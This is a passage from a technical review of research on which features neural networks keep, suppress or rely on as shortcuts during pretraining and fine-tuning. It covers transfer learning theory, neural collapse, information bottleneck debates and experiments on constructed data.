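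The correlations between individual features can be much weaker than this. In a second version of the model, Mohamud and Brink gave each task k input numbers, with every pair of inputs correlated at α, and let each label depend on the sum of its own k numbers. The two sums have correlation αk/(1 − α + αk). For α = 0.1, that is 0.1 when k = 1, 0.53 when k = 10 and 0.92 when k = 100, so a hundred weak associations between animals and scenery can help Bob about as much as one strong one.

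### A mixture that one feature fits best

Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025) argue in *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For* that a network can lose a needed feature even when its pretraining data include the later task. Alice, by contrast, never trained on Bob's task, so it may seem unsurprising that she kept little of his feature.

The counterexample has two possible features, φ₁ and φ₂, and four points. The points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have the label +1, while (0, 1) and (0, −1) have the label −1. The pretraining data mix four components, each with half its examples at one point and a quarter at each of the two points with the other label. A single feature is enough to classify any one component perfectly.

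In the mixture, no straight line separates the two labels. The best a line can do is to get three points right and give up the one with the fewest examples. In the table, the shares of the components are invented, and they leave (−1, 0) with the fewest examples, 20% of the total. The best rule is then to answer +1 whenever φ₁ is above 0.5. It does not use φ₂. If the network keeps only the features its rule needs, Bob receives φ₁ alone:

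| Point with half the component's examples | Share of the mixture | Accuracy of the pretrained rule | Accuracy of a new linear probe on φ₁ | Accuracy of training on the component alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| (−1, 0) | 20% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| (0, 1) | 22% | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| (0, −1) | 18% | 75% | 75% | 100% |

The 75% ceiling holds for any linear probe on φ₁. In the last two components, φ₁ is 0 for the half of the examples labelled −1, and +1 or −1 for the two quarters labelled +1. A probe with one input can only set a threshold, and no threshold separates 0 from both +1 and −1, so the probe misclassifies at least a quarter of the examples however much data Bob has. Which half of the components fails is arbitrary. If (0, −1) had been the rarest point, the network would have kept φ₂ and failed on the first two components.

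Much of the argument rests on the assumption that training discards φ₂, but the logistic loss alone would give it a small weight. With the shares above, (0, 1) is slightly more common than (0, −1), so φ₂ still correlates with the label. Yang, Zhang and Bottou prove that a feature correlated with the label in one component stays correlated in almost every mixture. They say training discards such features because it is biased towards using few features, and they trace this bias to large training steps, early stopping and weight decay. In their account, weight decay spreads weight over the available features in the last layer, as it did for Alice, but in the layers below it prunes features that are slow to help.

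A more serious objection is that φ₁ already contains all the information needed. Its square is 1 at both points labelled +1 and 0 at both labelled −1, so a small nonlinear classifier on φ₁ would get all four components right. Yang, Zhang and Bottou defend the linear restriction with the approximation behind the neural tangent kernel. If fine-tuning barely moves the weights, even full fine-tuning amounts to fitting a linear classifier with the pretrained network's gradients as inputs. The same four-point pattern could occur among those inputs, and a linear classifier could not solve it.

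The counterexample holds for a linear probe, but for full fine-tuning it shows only that the failure is possible, not that it is likely. A network has a gradient for every weight, often millions of them, and these gradients can depend on a feature that the output ignores. In the earlier example where Alice's weight on the scene was zero, the gradient for that weight was still proportional to x₂. The approximation also fails when fine-tuning moves the weights far enough to form new features, as in Boursier and Flammarion's proof that a network can learn a feature it lacked.

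Yang, Zhang and Bottou also restrict their claim to networks that still make errors on the pretraining data, since in their view a network without errors would have learned every feature. That seems to overestimate such networks, which can also eliminate errors by memorising the exceptions, as the waterbird networks did. Their proposed remedy, joining several separately trained networks, relies on different training runs keeping different features.

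### What fine-tuning leaves untouched

A shortcut that Bob does not want can also survive. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues explain this with a linear classifier that starts from Alice's weights. For one of Bob's photographs x with label y, the gradient of the logistic loss is

(σ(w·x) − y) x,

which is a multiple of x. Every update therefore lies in the span of Bob's inputs, the set of all their weighted sums. If a direction u is at right angles to every one of his inputs, w·u never changes.

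Suppose Alice's classifier treats a certain watermark as strong evidence of a dog, and the input number for that watermark is zero in all of Bob's photographs. Training on those photographs will never change the watermark's weight, and Bob won't find the problem in testing unless his test photographs include the watermark. If he has fewer training photographs than each photograph has input numbers, there must be some directions in which training doesn't change the weights. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers, so training on a thousand photographs leaves the weights unchanged in more than 149,000 independent directions.

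Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, turn the argument into a theorem about where training ends. If the later inputs lie in a subspace W and the logistic loss has a minimum, gradient descent with a suitable learning rate converges to

ŵ = w* + (the part of the starting weights orthogonal to W),

where w* depends only on the later data. Pretraining then has no influence on how the final classifier treats inputs inside W, and it determines how the classifier extends beyond W. The untouched part may be a harmful shortcut, but it may also be useful knowledge, such as how to recognise animals at night when Bob has only daytime photographs.

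From this, Cohen-Wang and colleagues derive a rule of thumb: pretraining helps with inputs unlike anything in the fine-tuning data, but does not correct a bias within those data. They tested this by fine-tuning pretrained vision transformers on altered ImageNet pictures. Compared with networks trained from scratch to the same ordinary accuracy, the pretrained ones did much better on upside-down pictures and on tints absent from fine-tuning. They did almost no better when a tint that had been correlated with the label in fine-tuning no longer was. The rule has exceptions. In Lim and colleagues' test with dark cats, pretraining did reduce reliance on a shortcut in the fine-tuning data. Unlike the models covered by the linear theorem, deep networks with different starting weights can end up making different predictions even on inputs like those they trained on.

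#### Weight decay

Salman and colleagues' argument leaves out weight decay, which changes the conclusion in principle. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, each step also multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ. A direction missing from Bob's inputs gets no gradient to make up for the loss, so after t steps the classifier's reliance on it has shrunk by a factor of

(1 − ηλ)ᵗ ≈ e^(−ηλt).

If Bob trained for long enough, the watermark's weight would shrink to zero. A linear classifier with weight decay has a single best solution regardless of its starting weights, and that solution lies in the span of the later inputs.

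Real fine-tuning is much too short for weight decay to have much effect on a shortcut. In one experiment, Salman and colleagues fine-tuned on 970 photographs of cats and dogs for 25 passes in batches of 256, or about 100 steps. The learning rate was 0.005 and the decay strength 0.00005, so ηλt is about 0.000025. They also used momentum of 0.9, which carries earlier updates forward and multiplies the effect by about ten. A linear classifier with these settings would lose about 0.025% of its reliance on the watermark. Losing half would take about 277,000 steps, or 69,000 passes through the photographs.

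For pretraining on ImageNet, by contrast, the same researchers used a learning rate of 0.5, a decay strength of 0.0005 and about 20,000 steps. If the learning rate averaged half its stated value, the exponent is about 25 with momentum, and a weight that received no gradient would shrink by a factor of 70 billion. The same penalty can therefore erase what the pretraining task does not use, even though it has almost no effect on what goes unused in the later task.

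#### From one layer to many

The span argument applies only loosely to deep networks. ResNet-18, the network in most of these experiments, turns each photograph into 512 numbers before its last layer. If Bob trains only that layer, his 970 photographs can span all 512 directions, so training can change the layer's weights in every direction. He also normally replaces Alice's last layer with a new one, because his labels differ from hers. The watermark can still affect his answers, because the frozen layers respond to it and may shift the representation along directions that his new layer uses. This mechanism differs from the one in the linear example, and it works even if Bob's last layer starts from zero.

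When fine-tuning changes several layers, the size of a pretrained feature also affects how fast it can change. The simplest model of this is a diagonal linear network, in which each input number passes through its own pair of weights, whose product acts as a single weight. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight in its pair, so features that pretraining has made large change quickly and absent ones change slowly. Anguita (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, calculated the exact error on the later task for such networks and found four regimes, which differ in whether the network can reuse old features and refine them. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layers allow both, which helps when the later task needs only some of the pretraining features. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal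 Linear Networks* (2026) shows that when pretraining has already found most of the inputs relevant to the later task, those inputs and the signs of their weights alter which solution gradient descent favours.

### Neural collapse

Yang, Zhang and Bottou assumed that training reduces a representation to the few features its task needs. As support they cite Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, who studied what happens when developers continue to train a classifier after it has stopped making errors on the training set. They measured three standard types of network on seven image datasets and found that four things happen together in the last layer before the output:

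1. The representations of all training images in a class move towards their average.
2. The class averages, measured from the overall average, become equally long and spread out as far as possible. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches −1/(C − 1).
3. The output layer's weights for each class line up with that class's average.
4. The network's answer becomes the class whose average is nearest.

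Under full collapse, Alice's two-class network would map every cat to one point and every dog to another, so no probe, linear or not, could tell an indoor cat from an outdoor one. If 80% of dogs were outdoors and 80% of cats indoors, Bob could reach at most 80% accuracy, by using the animal as a proxy for the setting. A thousand-class network would leave him at most 999 dimensions, all of which separate the classes.

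But the measured collapse is only partial. Papyan and colleagues compared variation within classes to variation between them, using only training images. That ratio falls towards zero without reaching it, and a probe can rescale the small differences that remain. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows a ResNet-18 that does not collapse in the same way on test images.

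A network trained on coarse labels can still represent finer distinctions within them. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 photographs into five pairs, such as cat with ship and dog with aeroplane. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels until its representations formed five tight clusters. Each cluster contained two smaller ones, which corresponded to the original classes and were still visible after 1,000 passes through the data. They then used a clustering method to assign ten labels without using the true ones, and trained a linear classifier on the result. It identified the original classes of test images with over 93% accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels.

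Cats and ships look so different that a network probably needs a separate detector for each to recognise the merged class. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about a feature like scenery, which can vary within a class without helping to identify it. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu also prove that clusters with the same label stay separable in a simple network with one hidden layer, but these clusters too are distinct groups of inputs that the network has to recognise.

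Even incomplete collapse may make a representation less useful for other tasks. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* reports several settings in which more collapse on the training set goes with worse results on later tasks. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) compares two layers of one small vision transformer trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Probes on the more collapsed layer had an average error of 63.5% across eight other datasets, against 52.6% for the less collapsed one. On the original task, the more collapsed layer did slightly better, with an error of 32.0% against 33.9%. Since the layers also differ in depth, collapse may not account for the whole gap. Either way, it is worth trying a probe on an earlier layer.

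### Do networks compress away what they do not need?

Neural collapse concerns the last layer. A broader and older claim is that training makes every layer discard irrelevant information, and that this is why deep networks work on new data. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby put it forward in 2017 as part of the information bottleneck theory. They measured each layer's mutual information with the input and with the label, meaning the number of bits the layer reveals about each. In small networks, the layers gained information about both during a short fitting phase, then lost information about the input during a much longer compression phase.

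If that were true in general, a long-trained network would be a poor starting point for a different task. Andrew Saxe and colleagues challenged the claim in 2018. The original networks used an activation function called tanh, which flattens large values towards −1 or +1. According to *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), the compression phase disappeared when Saxe and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *The learning phases in NN* (2022) reports that they also found that networks can do well on new data without compressing, and that fitting and compression happen at the same time rather than one after the other.

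How much information a layer keeps about its input is hard to define for an ordinary network. For example, a layer might have the single output T = x₁ + 0.001x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and each is −1 or +1. T has four possible values, one for each combination, so it contains both bits. Rounding T to one decimal place leaves only x₁. A linear probe on the exact value can recover x₂ at most 75% of the time, because the sign of x₂ alternates as T increases. Whether the layer has compressed x₂ or kept it depends on the measurement. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021) therefore calls the problem ill-posed for such networks, and points out that networks built to be invertible cannot lose information at all.

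Later work has narrowed the disagreement without settling it:

- The 2019 paper on adaptive estimators fitted the measurement to each network's range of values, and found some compression even without tanh.
- Marylou Gabrié and colleagues found in 2019 that ReLU networks can compress when the input has both relevant and irrelevant parts.
- *Information Bottleneck* (2021) avoided estimation by using networks whose units have a limited set of values. *The learning phases in NN* summarises the result as consistent compression only in the output layer.
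- *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review, describes the evidence as inconsistent and cites work that equates falling mutual information with geometric compression, in which representations draw closer together.

Geometric compression is the more useful idea for Bob. Paccolat and colleagues' networks compressed in this sense when they became nearly insensitive to irrelevant directions. A feature compressed into a tiny range still exists, but a probe needs large weights to read it, and noise or a weight penalty can easily interfere.

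Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, used a linear decoder to try to reconstruct small patches of each layer's input from that layer's output in 13 trained image networks. They then replaced the layer's weights with random ones and repeated the test. On average, trained layers kept less of their input than random ones in 10 of the 13 networks. The differences were mostly small, ranging from 10.3 percentage points less of the input's variance to 3.9 points more. In three of the ten networks, the difference was under one point, which Spiridonov and colleagues regard as too small to distinguish from the effect of the choice of decoder.

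The shape of the network mattered far more. In seven of the nine ImageNet networks, the share of variance recovered from the larger filters fell from nearly 100% in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last, and random weights lost information in the same places. The main predictor was the number of dimensions a layer's input occupied relative to the number of outputs available. The directions that the weights learned in training preserved more of the input, but their uneven strengths and the rarer activation of units preserved less. The test measures variance, so a small detail that Bob's task depends on hardly affects the score. It gives little support to the idea that training strips each layer of everything irrelevant, but it cannot show whether a particular feature survives.

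### How large a representation should be

Keeping more features from pretraining doesn't always help a later task. *Optimal Representation Size* (Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model in which pretraining applies principal component analysis to unlabelled inputs. This finds the directions along which the inputs vary most, and pretraining keeps the top m of p directions. The downstream learner then fits a linear regression to n labelled examples, using only each input's coordinates along those m directions.

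If a discarded direction carries part of Bob's signal, he loses that part. If he keeps too many directions, he has too few examples to estimate their weights. For m below n, the second cost is

m/(n − m) × (label noise + signal lost in the discarded directions).

With 200 labelled examples, the multiplier is about 0.05 for 10 directions, 1 for 100 and 19 for 190. It grows without limit as the number of directions, m, approaches the number of examples, n, and falls again once m exceeds n.

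The best representation size depends on how much data each stage has. If both stages have little data, Bob should keep nearly the whole representation, because pretraining cannot reliably find the important directions. If pretraining has plenty of data and Bob has few examples, a very small representation works best, provided his task is aligned with the direction that dominates the pretraining data. If he has many examples, he again needs little or no compression.

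With unlimited pretraining data, the analysis gives a simple condition for when Bob has enough examples that dropping a few directions no longer helps:

n > p × (1 + 1/(R(1 − r²))).

R is the ratio of signal to noise in his labels, and r is the cosine of the angle between his task and the dominant direction. For p = 1,000 and R = 1, the threshold is 2,000 examples if his task is unrelated to that direction (r = 0). It rises to 11,000 if r² = 0.9, because most of what he would discard is then noise.

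Njaradi and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pythia, a family of language models with published snapshots from throughout pretraining. They reduced the models' representations to different sizes and trained linear probes to classify the sentiment of film reviews. With 2,000 labelled examples, models with longer pretraining benefited from stronger compression. With larger sets, the probes did best with little or no compression. Larger representations were also better with only about 100 examples, which Njaradi and colleagues attribute to a weak match between the task and the dominant directions.

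In this model, whether a feature survives depends on how much it varies, so pretraining favors some features over others even without labels. A background that varies a lot between photographs will survive strong compression, while a small mark that decides Bob's label may not. In the Pythia tests, the researchers had the full representation and chose its size with the later task in view. Bob can do the same if Alice's network has kept the directions he needs, but he cannot recover discarded directions by choosing a different m.

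## Experiments on constructed data: which features networks keep and suppress

The theories are hard to check on ordinary images because there is no list of the features in a photograph. Experimenters therefore build their own inputs, choosing the features and how often each one agrees with the label, and train a network on them. They train linear probes on the network's layers to find out which features it represents. They then scramble one feature in the test inputs and check whether the network's answers change, which shows whether it uses that feature.

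### Shape, texture and colour

Hermann and Lampinen generated 100,000 images, each showing one of ten shapes with one of ten textures in one of ten colours, at a random position and angle. They trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to name one of these features while the other two varied independently. The test images included values of the other two features that had never appeared in training, so a network trained on colour might have to name the colour of a new shape.

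Even untrained networks, with random weights, passed on a lot of information. Linear probes decoded colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer (one that applies the same small filters across the whole image). They decoded shape less accurately and texture least accurately, but both well above chance. In a second dataset, each image showed a large letter made of small copies of a different letter. Probes on the same untrained layer identified either letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4% for guessing.

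Training made the target feature easier to decode, unless probes could already decode it perfectly. It made the other features harder to decode than in the untrained network, an effect Hermann and Lampinen call suppression, but probes still decoded them better than chance. For example, a linear probe for texture would do worse on a network trained to classify shape than on one with random weights.

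Those suppressed features did not help predict the label. In the next experiment, two features agreed perfectly, so that every triangle was red, for example, and either feature was enough to predict the label. The networks still favoured colour over shape, and shape over texture. In some layers of AlexNet, the less favoured feature was harder for probes to read after training than before, even though it predicted the label perfectly. The favoured feature was always the one that probes had read more easily from the untrained network.

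In a further test, one feature defined the label and a second matched it with a probability that ranged from 10% (no link) to 90%. The second feature was no more readable than in an untrained network until the link was very strong, and at 90% it was slightly more readable. Mohamud and Brink's two-number model behaves in roughly the same way, since under squared error the weight on the scene stays small until the correlation is strong.

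Hermann and Lampinen used 32-bit strings instead of images to test whether an easy feature can displace a more predictive one. Half of the bits encoded an easy feature that a single linear layer could extract, and the other half encoded a hard feature that required an XOR. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. When the easy feature matched it only 80% of the time, a small network already relied more on the easy one.

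Probes could recover the hard feature reliably only from networks that used it, and non-linear probes did little better than linear ones. From the other networks, probes could still read a single bit of the hard half with about 80% accuracy. These networks had kept much of the information needed to compute the hard feature but had not combined it. The training set had only 256 strings, and the compression account predicts that more data would favour the harder feature.

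Comparing whole representations can hide such differences. When the researchers trained a network to report both features, its representation closely resembled that of a network trained on data where the easy feature was always right. The easy feature dominated the similarity score even though the first network also represented the hard one.

### One simple feature against 249 complex ones

Networks find an XOR hard to learn even when no other feature competes with it. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) instead used complex features that networks learn quickly when no simpler feature is available.

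Each input in their slab data is a list of numbers, any one of which determines the label. The first number is simple because one threshold separates the classes. It lies between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other. For each of the other numbers, the classes occupy five alternating bands, or slabs, so separating them takes four thresholds.

Shah and colleagues tested which features a trained network uses by replacing a feature's value in each test input with its value from another, randomly chosen input, which breaks the feature's link to the label. They trained a network with 2,000 hidden units on inputs with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each a single number. The network still separated the classes perfectly when they scrambled all 249 complex features, but did no better than guessing when they scrambled only the simple one. Networks of this kind learned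 the complex features without error once the researchers removed the simple one, so they were large enough and had enough data to learn them.

The researchers then made the simple number unreliable, so that a network using it alone could reach at most 95% accuracy, while each complex number, now with seven bands, still allowed 100%. The networks reached about 95% on new examples, and about 50% when the simple number was scrambled. The networks scored between 98% and almost 100% on the training examples, so they had memorised most of the exceptions, as the waterbird networks did. Searching over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help, though Shah and colleagues note that they cannot rule out a setting that would.

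Here the simple feature reduced accuracy even on new data from the same source. This does not contradict the compression account, in which a network learns the better rule once the dataset is large enough. The training set was large enough for the network to learn the complex features on their own, but the network may need many more examples to learn to use them in place of a simple feature that is already 95% accurate.

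An image version of the test joins a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection to a photograph from CIFAR-10. Every image in one class combines a 0 with a car, and every image in the other combines a 1 with a truck. Four standard networks classified these images perfectly, and scrambling the photographs did not change their answers. GoogLeNet, one of the four, told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it trained on the photographs alone.

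Combining several networks did not solve the problem, because each had learned the same simple feature. Neither did adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to cause mistakes. Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer.

### Making a network use the photograph

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, got a small network to use the CIFAR half of the joined images without telling it which half to use. The method trains a series of networks and prevents each from using the directions on which earlier ones relied most:

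1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. Apply a singular value decomposition to each weight matrix W and save the three strongest input directions as columns of a matrix V.
3. Reset the weights and train again, but remove the saved directions from every gradient, replacing ∇W with ∇W(I − VVᵀ). Do the same to the weights.
4. Add the new network's strongest directions to V and repeat.

To test whether a network relied on the digit or the photograph, Yunis replaced either one with its counterpart from the other class and kept the label. In early rounds, swapping the digit made nearly every answer wrong, while swapping the photograph changed nothing. In later rounds, swapping the photograph caused errors in more than 70% of cases, and swapping the digit in fewer than half.

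The strongest first-layer directions show how this happened. In the first round, they were simple detectors for the two digits. Later networks used ever finer details of the pen strokes, then turned to the photograph once the method had blocked most of the digit's signal. Their error on new images also rose, because cars and trucks are harder to tell apart than 0 and 1. The method blocks whatever the network learns first, so it would block a core feature as readily as a shortcut.

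Yunis also used a linear probe to test whether the early networks had discarded the photograph. The probe distinguished cars from trucks with 65% accuracy in one group of early networks and 69% in a group of late ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The early networks therefore kept some information about the photograph, even though scrambling it didn't affect their answers. These accuracies may overstate what the networks had learned, because the probe was nearly as large as the original network. Another way to test for this information is to retrain only the last layer on joined images.

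The method did not work on larger networks. Yunis trained groups of ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet and used a linear probe to classify the hundred kinds of object in another dataset. Groups trained with blocked directions reached 30.4%, about the same as the 29.8% for groups that differed only in their random starting weights. Two directions can be at right angles and still carry the same information, so a network can relearn an old feature in a new position. Yunis raised accuracy to 35.7% by instead penalising each new network for representing the images the same way as an earlier one. In language modelling, no version of this penalty beat ordinary groups of networks.

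### A silent output can hide a feature that is still present

Scrambling tests only the output, and even a linear probe can miss a feature. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) studied this in a network small enough to trace each feature's contribution. The network compresses 16 input numbers into 4 and tries to reconstruct all 16. Each input number is a feature that is absent, or zero, 90% of the time. Two features, A and B, point in exactly opposite directions in the compressed space.

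The researchers froze the compression and trained the output for B to stay near zero. They measured detection as the chance that this output was higher for an input with B than for one without, where 0.5 is guessing. After the training, the average over 100 networks was 0.505. Restoring only the bias, a constant added to the score for B before the network sets negative values to zero, raised the average to 0.815. The score had still been responding to B, but the lower bias had kept it below zero.

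The recovery was incomplete. At a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, the restored output detected only 36% of inputs containing B. A stronger output does not prove recovery. When the researchers took the absolute value of the hidden score instead, the output grew but responded more strongly to A than to B.

They then let the compression change too, and trained 30 of these networks further in different ways:

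| Further training | Linear probe for B | Decision-tree probe | Decision-tree probe with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.867 | 0.931 | 0.915 |
| All outputs except B | 0.508 | 0.718 | 0.506 |
| All outputs except B, with B absent from the inputs | 0.702 | 0.927 | 0.915 |
| Only the output for B | 0.882 | 0.944 | 0.923 |

In the second row, the loss did not include the output for B, yet B's contribution to the compressed space shrank from 0.2 to 0.0025. B is independent of the other inputs, so it only interferes with their reconstruction, and the network reduces its errors by shrinking B's contribution. When B was absent from the inputs, its contribution did not change. Similar interference may be why Hermann and Lampinen's networks suppressed features that the label did not depend on.

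With a linear probe, B would seem to have disappeared, but a probe made of decision trees could still detect it. Adding a little noise to the compressed numbers made that probe fail too. B was still present, but on such a small scale that it would be hard to use in a later task. Samanta and colleagues restored the bias from a saved copy, which someone with only the final network would not have. They do not claim that large language models behave the same way.

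### Separating predictivity from availability

In the experiments on bits and slabs, the easy and hard features required different kinds of rules. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) instead used two features of the same kind and separately controlled their predictivity (how reliably a feature indicates the label) and availability (how easily a network can extract it).

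Each example starts from two numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature. Both follow bell curves with a spread of 1, centred at +μ for one class and −μ for the other, and each feature has its own μ. A feature's predictivity is the share of examples in which its sign matches the label. For μ = 1.28 this is 90%, and for μ = 1.04 it is 85%. The network receives 100 numbers, given by

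x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c,

where w_s and w_c are fixed random directions of length 1. Raising α_s makes the shortcut larger in the input, and so more available, without making it more predictive.

Some reliance on the shortcut is correct, because the shortcut carries information about the label. In most of the experiments, the two numbers had a correlation of 0.6 within each class. With that correlation, and predictivities of 85% for the shortcut and 90% for the core feature, the best possible classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times as much weight as the shortcut. A fair measure of a network's reliance on the shortcut has to compare the network with that classifier.

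For this, Hermann and colleagues used a grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c. They compared how often the answers matched the sign of each number. In ordinary cases their score works out as

reliance = 2 × (share matching the shortcut − share matching the core feature).

Reliance is 1 for a classifier that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the core feature. A network's shortcut bias is its reliance minus that of the best possible classifier.

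Networks relied more on the more available feature when both were 90% predictive. If the shortcut was available enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive than the core feature. When the shortcut was 85% predictive and 64 times as large as the core feature, the bias increased with the number of layers. Linear networks showed little bias, but a single hidden layer of non-linear units was enough to produce it.

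Size in the image had a similar effect. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on images of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. The network favoured the larger object, even when its colour was less predictive. This may help explain why networks rely on backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the object does.

#### What the kernel theorem covers

Hermann and colleagues also used the neural tangent kernel to calculate how much rescaling one feature changes the form of the function that a network with one hidden layer learns. In a linear network, the two features have equal effect, whatever their sizes. In a network with ReLU units, the feature with the larger product αμ has more effect. A shortcut that is 85% predictive would therefore have more effect than a core feature that is 90% predictive once the shortcut was more than about 1.24 times as large.

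The theorem gives the direction of the bias but little information about its strength. The difference between the features first appears in the ninth derivative. The proof also assumes little variation within classes and replaces the ReLU kernel with a simpler approximation.

The linear result is also limited in meaning, because the kernel in that case has only one relevant eigenfunction. Rescaling a feature therefore changes the size of the learned function but not its form, and the measure does not depend on size. The eigenfunction still gives more weight to larger features, which is consistent with gradient starvation, where a linear model learned the larger input much faster. The linear networks in the experiments probably showed little bias for a different reason. The classes overlap, so the logistic loss has a single best solution, which a linear network approaches if it trains for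 long enough.

In a test on natural images, the researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on waterbirds, keeping the bird 99% predictive of the label and varying how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds against the wrong background fell much further than it would for the best possible classifier. Making the birds larger, covering parts of the background or removing its colour all improved accuracy on these birds.

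### Training without labels

Much pretraining uses no human labels, but the network can still learn shortcuts for its training task.

Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise which inputs belong together. One method, SimCLR, makes two altered copies, or views, of each picture. It trains the network to give these views similar representations and to give views of other pictures different ones. In *Zero-Flow Encoders*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a different random patch to the corner of each picture as a watermark, so that both views of a picture carried the same one. A network can solve the task just by matching the watermarks.

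They then used linear probes to classify the pictures. The table also includes a masked autoencoder, which reconstructs hidden parts of a picture, and the researchers' own method, which trains the representation of one view to keep whatever helps to predict the other:

| Training method | STL-10, clean | STL-10, watermarked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, watermarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 70.2% | 10.0% | 15.3% | 0.1% |
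| Masked autoencoder | 55.5% | 56.1% | 8.3% | 8.1% |
| Zero-flow encoder | 49.8% | 52.2% | 6.2% | 7.0% |

The watermark reduced SimCLR to chance accuracy on both STL-10, which has ten classes, and ImageNet, which has a thousand. SimCLR's loss is a form of cross-entropy, so the network has little left to learn once it can use the watermark to find the right match. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, the loss quickly fell close to zero.

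A random patch in the corner doesn't help a masked autoencoder reconstruct the rest of a picture, so the method still has to learn other features. When Wang and colleagues reconstructed pictures from the representations, those from the zero-flow encoder contained both the watermark and the scene, while those from SimCLR contained only the watermark. But on clean pictures, SimCLR was the best of the three methods by a wide margin.

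Ordinary text already contains cues like the artificial watermark. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (Moon, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) split a 125-million-parameter language model into two blocks and trained each with its own loss. In one test, the first block had to identify its own representation of a later point in the text among several alternatives.

At first, the alternatives came from the same text. The first block solved the task by encoding the position of each token (a word or piece of a word) and discarding the content. Its loss fell to about 0.3, compared with 8.3 for guessing. But the second block had to predict the next token from these representations, and its loss stayed at about 7.25. When the first block was trained on next-token prediction instead, the second block's loss was about 2.9.

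The researchers then took the alternatives from the same position in other texts, so that position alone could not reduce the loss below about 2.8. They also trained the first block to predict the next token. The contrastive loss still fell to about 0.5, because the block combined position with features that roughly identified the document. The full model's loss was 0.154 higher than that of a model trained as a whole. Without the contrastive task, splitting the model had raised the loss by only 0.028.

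Moon and colleagues ran each configuration once, and only on models split in this way. Still, the test shows that removing one shortcut can lead a network to use another. Predicting the actual next token is harder to do with a shortcut, because neither position nor the document's identity determines that token.

### When noise favours a simpler rule

A network can also learn too simple a rule when no shortcut is present. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on strings of bits. They computed each label from the original string, then flipped some of the bits at random before showing the string to the network. They tested whether the network would learn the rule that produced the labels and apply it correctly to strings with no flipped bits.

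The best rule for noisy data can fail on clean data. Suppose, as an invented example, that the label is 1 only if three particular bits are all 1, and that each bit flips with probability 0.25. When the network sees three 1s, the chance that all three were originally 1 is 0.75³, or about 42%. Even then, 0 is the better guess, so the best rule for the noisy data is to always answer 0. On clean strings, that rule fails on every example labelled 1.

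The transformers did learn some rules from noisy strings, including the majority value among an odd number of bits and whether the number of 1s among a few bits is odd. These rules are special because they are also the best rules for noisy inputs. On random rules that depend on a few bits, the transformers usually failed on clean strings, although their accuracy on noisy ones was close to the best possible.

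Peters and colleagues measure complexity by sensitivity, the average number of bits in a string that would each change the answer if flipped alone. The three-bit rule in the example has a sensitivity of 0.75, and always answering 0 has a sensitivity of zero. They found that the best rule for noisy data is rarely more sensitive than the original rule. They attribute the failures to this together with the transformers' own preference for simple rules. In cases like the invented example, the data alone would cause the failure, and more data with the same noise would not fix it.

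### From constructed to natural images

In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar preference for simple features in natural images whose classes depend mainly on texture, such as tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground. They split each image into low frequencies, which describe gradual changes such as shading, and high frequencies, which describe fine detail.

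Networks trained on the full images relied heavily on a few of the lowest frequencies. Removing these from both the training and test images raised accuracy by up to 10% on ordinary test images and by up to 40% on images with artificial fog. On tissue samples, for example, a ResNet-50 improved from 84% to 88%. Shrinking the images made the networks rely even more on the lowest frequency.

This is the best evidence here that an easy feature can lower accuracy in natural data even when conditions do not change, a result like that of Shah and colleagues. It is less precise than the slab experiment because a low frequency can combine shading, camera effects and parts of the background, and removing it changes all of them at once. The effect also depends on the images. Removing low frequencies improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.6%, and on satellite and galaxy images it reduced accuracy on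 ordinary test images by about 1%.

Constructed data cannot show how often this happens, because the experimenter decides which features exist and how well each predicts the label. In the joined images, the digit always predicts the label correctly, so the photograph adds no further information about it. Natural images contain many overlapping features that predict the label imperfectly, so a network can improve its accuracy by combining them.

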